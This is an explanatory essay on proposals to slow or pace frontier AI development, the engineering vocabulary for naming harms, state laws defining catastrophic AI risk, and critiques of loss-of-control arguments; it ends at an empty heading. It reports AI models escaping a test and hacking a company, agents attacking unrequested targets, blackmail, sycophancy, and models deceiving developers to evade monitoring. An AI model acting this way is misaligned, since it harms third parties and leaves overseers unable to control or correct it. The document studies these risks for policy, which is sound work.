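# Naming the harm in AI-risk arguments, and what a policy to slow AI would have to specify

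## Calls to slow AI, from the 2023 letter to the proposals of 2026

Since March 2023, scientists, public figures and employees of AI companies have repeatedly called publicly for slowing the development of the most capable AI models, but they have asked for different things. The signers of the first letter wanted a six-month stop. A later, much larger group wanted a prohibition with no end date. The heads of several leading companies now speak of "pacing", meaning a limit on how fast the technology improves. The general word for all of these is "slowdown", which means any deliberate policy that delays more capable AI.

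### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest ones, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

In pretraining, engineers run an enormous quantity of text, code and other data through a neural network, on thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Then they train the model further to follow instructions and finish tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The company's own staff usually start using the model before the company releases it to the public. A restriction could apply at any of these stages, but a rule about release alone would leave a company free to train a stronger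 model and use it in-house.

All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train, study or run models. Engineers measure training compute in operations (usually abbreviated FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform.

Speed has become an issue because AI companies use their own models internally to write code. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI developers' code. A model that speeds up its developers' work brings the next model sooner, and the next model speeds them up further. This loop, in which developers use AI models to build more capable ones with less and less human work, is called recursive self-improvement.

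Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's proposals, divides the process into three stages. At first, humans design the experiments, write the code and grade the results, with some help from AI. Later, AI does most of that work and humans supervise. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with no human involvement. Parekh places the industry in the middle stage and uses the term only for the last, a narrower use than usual. The worry is that people need a fairly fixed amount of time to test a model and correct its faults, while the time between models keeps shrinking.

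### The public calls

The first call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. The signers asked all AI labs to immediately pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, for "at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover "all key actors". If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

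The 2023 letter specified how long the pause should last, a fallback, and a task for the time gained, but not how to measure which systems were "more powerful". The signers presented the harms as questions, asking whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to build minds that might replace humans, and to risk losing control of civilisation. No leading company paused in response.

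More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter at launch, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Later totals conflict, but both exceed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, while a stored copy of the same page shows 33,705.

The institute's second call, the Statement on Superintelligence, went further. It demands "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signers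 ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and included five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The launch was on 22 October 2025, the date of AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), although the institute's site gives September 2025 in its list of letters and March 2026 on the press release. AFP counted more than 700 names that day. The AI Safety Newsletter soon reported over 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. The counts differ because the list kept growing, mostly as members of the public signed.

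On 28 July 2026, staff of the frontier companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement. Until then, the pressure to slow AI had come mostly from outside the companies. The staff warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and observed that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, but asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" with which to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

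In 2026, staff at AI companies asked the US for a way to pace AI, so that the option would exist if they needed it later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described the request correctly. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC30, 2026), a CNN wire story, instead reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

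Stan's figure of 1,134 dates from the evening of the launch. The letter's own page showed 1,171 names the next day, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave 1,224. Mowshowitz also reprinted a breakdown by company, which the researcher Andrew Trask made on launch day with staff totals from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
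| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 4% of the combined workforce had signed, and half of those signers worked at one company. The seniority of some signers gives the list more weight than its size alone would. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the letter and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

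Six weeks later, on 12 September, came a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for writing it. Recursive self-improvement had sped up progress drastically since roughly the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

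1. Each frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

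Amodei saw little value in the delay proposed in 2023. He argued that researchers would have learned little from it because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Current models show both good behaviour and serious failures, which gives safety researchers something to study, and he thinks an extra "year or two" before critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable case for slowing down now rather than in 2023, but it addresses only part of what the 2023 signers wanted the time for. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute and liability for harm, none of which depended on having better models.

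*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moved from a plan for the industry to an outline for legislation. The outline had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (the outside assessors of the September plan), a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. As Parekh summarises the pacing element, the law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei also announced voluntary steps. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh notes that Amodei described these steps as experiments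 and did not promise to keep them permanently.

### Pause, pacing and ban

News reports often confuse pauses, pacing and permanent bans. A pause temporarily stops all capability advances, and the standard example is the one proposed in the 2023 letter. Pacing limits the rate of advance without stopping it, as in Amodei's plan. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, as in many countries' laws on human reproductive cloning.

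None of the five calls is for a permanent ban on AI. The Statement on Superintelligence comes nearest, but it specifies what would end its prohibition. One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it may differ little from a permanent ban, because the prohibition would never end if scientists never reached a consensus.

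The word "pause" has been ambiguous since the 2023 letter. The signers cited human cloning and eugenics as technologies on which society had already "hit pause", and hardly anyone expects those to resume. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That policy allows training and internal use to continue, so capabilities can still advance.

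### Who backed the September plan, and who did not

Politicians had asked for something similar before Amodei did. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on the frontier companies to work together on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Altman, Musk (now running an AI developer within SpaceX), Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all supported the essay within hours, by Parekh's account. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two days after the essay was published, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax",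 the Associated Press reported.

Support given within hours could not settle many terms, and the supporters did not agree on how pacing would work. OpenAI joined Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators, but the two companies differ on what comes after that first step. Amodei's second step is an agreed limit on the rate of progress, and he thinks parts of it need government support to be legal. OpenAI had said days earlier that it would work with other labs with or without such support. Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. On that reading, the slowdown is a by-product of doing safety work properly, and no one has to set a speed. A company could therefore sincerely endorse pacing as Altman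 describes it and still refuse the limit Amodei proposes.

Other critics accepted the account of the problem but objected to the industry's role in solving it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The November sequel's call for binding law partly answers that question, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

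The July letter's wording also drew complaints. Fortune (2026) called it "notably careful and slightly vague". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, went through the letter clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted. Soares argued that a reader could take "address emerging risks" to mean today's trouble with models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while a signer could privately mean machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it because fewer people would have signed a plainer letter.

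That may well have been the right tradeoff for a petition that asked only for preparation, but it works less well for a law. Amodei's September essay lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks of AI, and a single restriction would not affect them all equally. Holding back a release keeps a dangerous tool from criminals but does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Anyone judging a call to slow AI therefore has to ask which harm its supporters have in mind and exactly what they want done about it.

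## What it takes to name a harm

Engineers who design aircraft, chemical plants and power stations have to describe accidents before they happen, and have a vocabulary for doing so. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits AI because it covers the decisions of people and organisations as well as faults in machines. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, map who controls what, look for decisions that would bring those conditions about, and then ask why anyone would make such a decision.

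### Harm, hazard, risk and threat model

For Leveson and Thomas, a loss involves something stakeholders value, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission or a company's reputation, and the stakeholders choose which losses count. A harm is a loss that has happened, or would happen, to identifiable people, property or institutions.

A hazard is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, whether anyone dies depends on the release of radioactive material, the distance to the nearest city and the direction of the wind. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard.

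A well-written hazard includes the system, the dangerous condition and a link to a loss. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" qualifies when it is linked to loss of life. Leveson and Thomas advise against the word "unsafe", because a phrase like "unsafe flight" doesn't tell an engineer which condition to prevent. They also exclude conditions that a system needs in order to do its job. Being in flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft have to fly to do their job. Whether "a model more capable than any human" is a hazard under this rule depends on what one wants from AI. The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence want to prevent that condition, at least for now, while a company that hopes to build such a model safely regards it as the goal.

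Risk brings in probability: it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. STPA leaves probability out. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and they keep a dangerous decision on the list even where a backup system would probably catch it. (A "hazard rate", the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet, is a probability and so a different thing from a hazard.)

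A threat model is a stated chain of steps from a system's condition to a harm, with the actors at each step. In STPA the actors are controllers, which can be people, organisations or machines, such as a pilot, a regulator or an automatic brake. A controller can err by failing to act, acting when it should not, acting at the wrong time, or stopping too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas describe each "unsafe control action" in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. In one of their examples, an automatic braking system applies the brakes during a normal takeoff, which can keep the aircraft from gaining enough speed. The context is essential because the same action is correct on landing.

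### Applications to frontier AI

Researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to frontier AI. Simon Mylius published an early analysis in June 2025. In December, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) set out prompts to help operators find the ways they could lose control of a system that contains AI. It covers only a simple arrangement with one controller, and leaves groups of AI agents and recursive self-improvement for later work.

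*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed application. It uses public documents to model a typical frontier company that uses an AI agent to write its own code. The model's three controllers are the safety team, the software engineer and the agent. The paper identifies eight hazards, including an agent with more permissions than its task requires, an agent that works faster than the company can detect and stop its mistakes, and a company too dependent on the agent to shut it down safely.

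One example of an unsafe control action is a shutdown command that the safety team gives too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. This can happen without any component failing, because the alert may wait in a queue or approval may take longer than the agent needs to finish.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for the people responsible, and found that companies' published safety policies describe a power to pause or restrict a model but do not identify who holds it. A named official can approve temporary internal use before a full audit, but the researchers found no named official with authority to reduce a model's use. Each company may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot check a promise to pause if they do not know who would give the order.

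The study has two large limits. The researchers had no access to any company's operations, so they could not confirm that the hazards occur in practice, and they declined to rank the hazards. They also listed losses from the company's point of view, such as loss of intellectual property, revenue and control over its code. They treated society as a separate stakeholder outside the model, so the study does not identify who outside the company would be hurt.

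### Whether loss of control is itself a harm

Definitions of loss of control vary widely. The International AI Safety Report, in the version that Barrett and colleagues quote, describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Other writers also count temporary lapses. Barrett and colleagues also report disagreement about whether loss of control is itself a harm. They attribute to Gomez the view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm whatever happens next. The more common view is that it is a hazard, which may or may not lead to harm.

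The common view is more useful for judging a policy. If loss of control counts as a harm by definition, a person can warn of it without working out what would follow. An exception is when people value control itself. Citizens who can no longer change their government's decisions have lost something, even if the decisions are good. Carlucci and colleagues similarly list a loss on a smaller scale, a company's control over its own infrastructure.

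### Five questions

The engineers' terms supply four of the questions that someone claiming a harm should answer. The last comes from outside STPA, because a worst-case list only has to be complete, while someone who urges a policy is making a claim about the world that other people need a way to check.

1. Who loses what?
2. Through which event?
3. From which condition of the system?
4. Who could have prevented it?
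5. What observation would show the claim wrong?

"AI could escape human control" fails on all of them. "AI" can refer to any system, "human" can refer to anyone from one engineer to the whole species, and "could" is compatible with every observation.

The condition is the easiest part to repair. "A coding agent inside a frontier company has permission to delete data that its task does not involve, and it works faster than the safety team can react." An engineer can check both halves of that sentence, though nobody has lost anything yet. Next comes an event: the agent deletes a database, and the stop command arrives afterwards. Then the loss needs an owner. If the database holds hospitals' appointment records, the patients are the ones who suffer. With the remaining answers added, the claim reads:

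A coding agent inside a frontier company could delete appointment records that the company stores for hospitals, causing patients to miss treatment. This could happen if the agent has permission to delete data unrelated to its task and the safety team's stop command comes too late. The company's head of security could prevent it by removing that permission. The claim is wrong about any company whose staff repeatedly stop the agent in time during surprise drills, or whose hospital customers can restore the records within the hour.

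This passes, but it is far narrower than what most people mean by the original sentence. A broad claim is also more likely to be true than any one scenario under it, because it is true if any of the scenarios is. But a broad claim doesn't help in choosing a remedy. Removing a permission, for example, would not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Larger harms can pass the same test, but each needs its own account. A warning of human extinction already specifies who loses what, but it still needs the event, the condition and the observation.

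### How lawmakers define a catastrophe

Lawmakers face a similar task, because a company cannot comply with a duty to avoid disaster in general. California's definition, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), combines an amount of harm with a way of causing it. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

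- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute's definition, each of the three kinds of conduct counts only if it could also lead to harm on the stated scale. Summaries sometimes omit this condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, so a model that escaped its developer's control for an hour would count as a catastrophe by itself.

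The figure of 50 was a political choice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100 people. The final law also excludes some risks, however many people they might kill. One exclusion covers information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would presumably include lawful military operations.

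New York eventually adopted the same definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered a narrower standard than California's. Amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced much of the text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended Act copies the term "catastrophic risk" from California. The Act also drops a separate threshold of $100 million in computing costs and adopts California's rule on which models count, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes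 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The European Union took a different approach in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models "with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples that range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

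| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | No fixed number |
| Pathways | Weapons assistance; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | Same | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks |
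| Developers | Those whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same threshold for models | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |

Of the five questions, California's definition best answers those about the loss and the event, and it identifies the developer as a party that could have prevented the harm. It is weakest on the condition of the system, because the law leaves each large developer to define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and does not define evading control. The European Code has roughly the opposite strengths. It describes a condition, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but does not specify what anyone would lose as a result. Carlucci and colleagues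 concluded that neither text defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

The wording may not last. Illinois has now enacted a frontier AI law too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. A month later Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules on matters such as kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The California Department of Technology is separately collecting comments on SB 53's definitions for a report to the legislature.

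### Hard cases

In the engineers' terms, a near miss is a hazard without a harm. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from people. The release still belongs in the analysis, because the wind may blow the other way next time. California's law calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident", but three of the four types require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that New York's list also includes this type. A model that openly breaks out of a test environment and injures nobody fits none of the four types,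 so in this respect the statutory list is narrower than the engineers' idea of a hazard.

Harm that is spread thinly can still be large. Suppose a model acting on its own defrauds 20 million people of $100 each. The total, $2 billion, is above California's threshold, and theft by false pretences is on its list of conduct. But the harm must also come from "a single incident". One automated campaign might qualify, but thousands of criminals who each run a small fraud with the same model probably would not, even if the victims lost just as much. Slight damage to many people's judgement or mental health does not count unless it amounts to serious injury. The European Code can cover some of these cases because it lists harmful manipulation and sets no minimum. When the five questions are applied to thinly spread harm, the hard part is evidence. No single victim's loss would prove much, so anyone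 claiming such a harm has to predict a measurable change across the population, such as a rise in fraud losses compared with earlier years.

A gradual loss of control is harder still to name. Barrett and colleagues summarise a distinction that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others have drawn between decisive and accumulative loss of control. The decisive kind is a quick and overt takeover. In the accumulative kind, threats and weaknesses that AI causes build up until some trigger makes the system collapse. Carlucci and colleagues found a small version of this inside their model company. Staff grant one exception after another to the agent's permissions, and they remove alerts that have never caught anything. Each decision is sensible alone, but together they weaken every safeguard at once. California's definition could apply to the trigger, if enough people died in it, but it doesn't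 cover the years in which the safeguards weakened.

A claim about gradual loss can still pass the five questions if it includes a point at which people would notice the loss. Suppose a benefits agency hands its decisions to an AI model and lays off its caseworkers. Five years later a court orders the agency to stop using the model, but the agency can't comply without leaving claimants unpaid for months. The harm is the claimants' lost income, the event is the court order, and the condition is that the agency depends too heavily on the model to shut it down. The agency's director could have prevented this by keeping enough trained staff. The claim is wrong if the agency can switch the model off for a week each year and still pay everyone on time.

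Most serious accidents have several contributors, and more than one of them may have been able to prevent the harm. If a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a hospital through a flaw the hospital had failed to fix, the criminal, the model's developer and the hospital all contributed. California's test of material contribution does not require the model to be the main cause, so the developer cannot escape the definition by pointing to the others. Leveson and Thomas warn that when several controllers share a process, each may assume that another will act. Their five-part form is a good remedy because it requires a separate entry for each party, stating the action that party controlled and when it mattered. The hospital's entry would be that its IT department did not install the available update before the attack.

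## The argument that AI-risk claims are too vague to act on

The best-known warnings about AI concern the whole human species, and several critics think that warnings on that scale leave out what a policymaker most needs to know. Together, their objections make an argument against slowing AI:

1. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe seldom give a mechanism, meaning the steps by which an AI model would bring the catastrophe about.
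2. Without a mechanism, nobody can test the argument.
3. Policymakers need a mechanism to know what to restrain.
4. These arguments therefore do not justify a slowdown.

Each of the critics below supplies only part of this argument, and some of them want urgent action of a different kind.

### The missing steps

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain most directly that AI-risk arguments don't explain how the harm would happen. They reviewed well-known accounts of loss of control and found them "comparatively vague". In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2012 account, a superintelligence pursues its own goals with no regard for human welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that nobody could contain such a system once it existed. Kulveit and colleagues described a slower process in 2025, in which people lose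 their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over their roles. Dubber and Lazar think these accounts show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't help anyone decide what to do. They criticise Bengio and colleagues for explaining how an AI agent's aims could clash with human interests but not how the agent would then cause large-scale damage.

Dubber and Lazar criticize vague accounts of AI risk for leading to the conclusion that "we could afford to wait for clearer empirical signs". They want governments to act now, and they offer their own threat model to show why.

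In Dubber and Lazar's threat model, a state builds an autonomous AI agent that can attack another country's electricity, fuel or water supply, because threatening those services is a powerful form of coercion. A small state might also want a system that retaliates even after an enemy has destroyed its government, as a cheaper substitute for nuclear weapons. These incentives push states to deploy such agents before they have finished testing them. If the operators then lose control, the agent can copy itself across networks, and unlike a rogue tank it never runs out of fuel or ammunition. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon. They thought the main missing piece was software that could reliably plan a whole operation.

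Dubber and Lazar question how a hostile AI model would do its damage. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, question an earlier step, how a model would become hostile. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is their response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Mechanize founders have a stake in the matter, since their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

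Developers train a model until it behaves well, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could produce that behaviour. They compare training to evolution, saying that nobody who knew only how natural selection works could have predicted that humans would love ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and will almost certainly not match ours. In their view, such an AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences once it became powerful enough.

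This explains how the hostility would arise, but not how the killing would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the killing with a story about a fictional AI called Sable. By the standard of the engineers' five questions, they describe the loss and the condition of the system but don't specify the event.

Barnett and colleagues criticize the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in a neural network. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it does not show that training is reliable enough. Upbringing gives parents roughly what they wanted, which may not be close enough for a very powerful system.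 A reader of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum added that humanlike preferences can also be dangerous, since a human who became superintelligent might cause a disaster too, probably for selfish reasons.

Researchers have since filled in many of the missing steps for smaller losses. For their model of a frontier company, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, verified them independently, and merged them into about 30 because the originals were too detailed to work with. In one, staff trust an agent because of its good record and stop checking its output. In another, the people in charge see exactly what the agent is doing but don't recognise it as a threat, because they never considered that kind of harm. These scenarios explain how the harm happens, but they end in losses for a company. The complaint about missing steps is fairest when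 the predicted harm is human extinction.

### The chess analogy

Some defenders of the broad warnings think they don't need to specify how AI would cause the harm. A beginner who plays the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does, but the beginner can still expect to lose. In the same way, people might be right to expect to lose to a superintelligent AI even if they don't know how it would win.

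The logic is sound, since one can often predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. But the beginner's confidence comes from somewhere. Chess players have ratings calculated from their past games, and a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives 99%. These figures mean something because many people have played many games under the same fixed rules. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligent AI, so there is no *d* to put into the formula.

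The starting positions differ too, because chess players begin with equal pieces, while humanity would begin in control of the power stations, chip factories and armies. If Carlsen gave up enough pieces, the beginner would win. The analogy also assumes that the AI is an opponent, which Barnett and colleagues dispute.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives another reason not to generalise from chess. AlphaZero learned to play better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but that took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to expand their trials slowly. Hacking, however, is more like chess than driving, and OpenAI's models hacked a real company in 2026. Someone who attacks a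 computer network can usually try again after a failure and often learns quickly whether an attempt worked.

The chess analogy is a good answer to the demand for an exact sequence of events, but it gives no reason to expect that the AI would be hostile or that it would win.

### Many improbable stories

Another reply is that every detailed story of catastrophe is improbable, but there are many such stories. Suppose there are 20 independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A critic who correctly calls each story unlikely could still badly underestimate the total risk.

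The weak point is the word "independent". Most of the stories depend on the same condition, for example that someone builds a very capable model whose aims conflict with people's. Suppose that this condition has a 10% chance, and that each of the 20 stories has a 20% chance if the condition is met. Each story still has a 2% chance overall, but the total is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), which is just under 10%. More stories can never raise it above 10%. (All these numbers are invented, and how far anyone can trust real estimates is a separate problem.)

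The number of stories is also a poor guide because it depends on how finely one divides them. Carlucci and colleagues had 250 scenarios and then 30 for the same company, although the company had become no safer. Both sides would do better to argue about the condition the stories share than about whether any one story is plausible.

### Whether anyone can test the warnings

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about AI models that precede superintelligence, and they think the book offers none. They don't ask the two to produce an unfriendly superintelligence.

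An online appendix to the book does list evidence from existing models. The examples include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is how models with alien drives would behave. Barnett and colleagues respond that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. But their own theory of "human drives" has the same fault they find in the book. People have lied, cheated, flattered and murdered, so it is hard to think of any misbehaviour by an AI model that would count against the theory.

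They also call the theory of alien drives unfalsifiable, but write that it would "most naturally predict" that we would catch AI models plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. These two charges conflict, because if the theory does predict that, people can test it. Their fuller charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory after each new observation. That is a fair complaint about how the two defend the theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid it by writing down their predictions in advance.

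Another commenter on the forum argued that some dangerous behaviour will not appear until models are very capable, so its absence now proves little, and that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who says that good behaviour in current models is no evidence of safety needs to explain why bad behaviour in the same models is evidence of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that developers train models to seem friendly, so a model would seem friendly whatever its real aims were, and misbehaviour that developers tried to remove is therefore more informative.

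Researchers can now test parts of the chain, even if they can't test the catastrophe at the end. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they can increasingly study whether models are able to undermine human control, how often models try to, and how both are changing. But nobody has tested the whole chain, and the same document describes the assessment of loss of control as still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

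The deepest disagreement is about how many chances developers will get. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that engineers must solve the problem while AI is weak, because they would not survive a first failure with a superintelligence to try again. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between weak AI and all-powerful AI. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice and correct faults. They credit this process with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

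This is the best argument in Barnett and colleagues' essay, and it gives some support to pacing. If AI becomes safe because people find and correct faults between versions, then recursive self-improvement is a danger on their account too, because it leaves less time between versions. Someone could agree with them about nearly everything and still want to limit how fast AI is developed.

### What policymakers need to know

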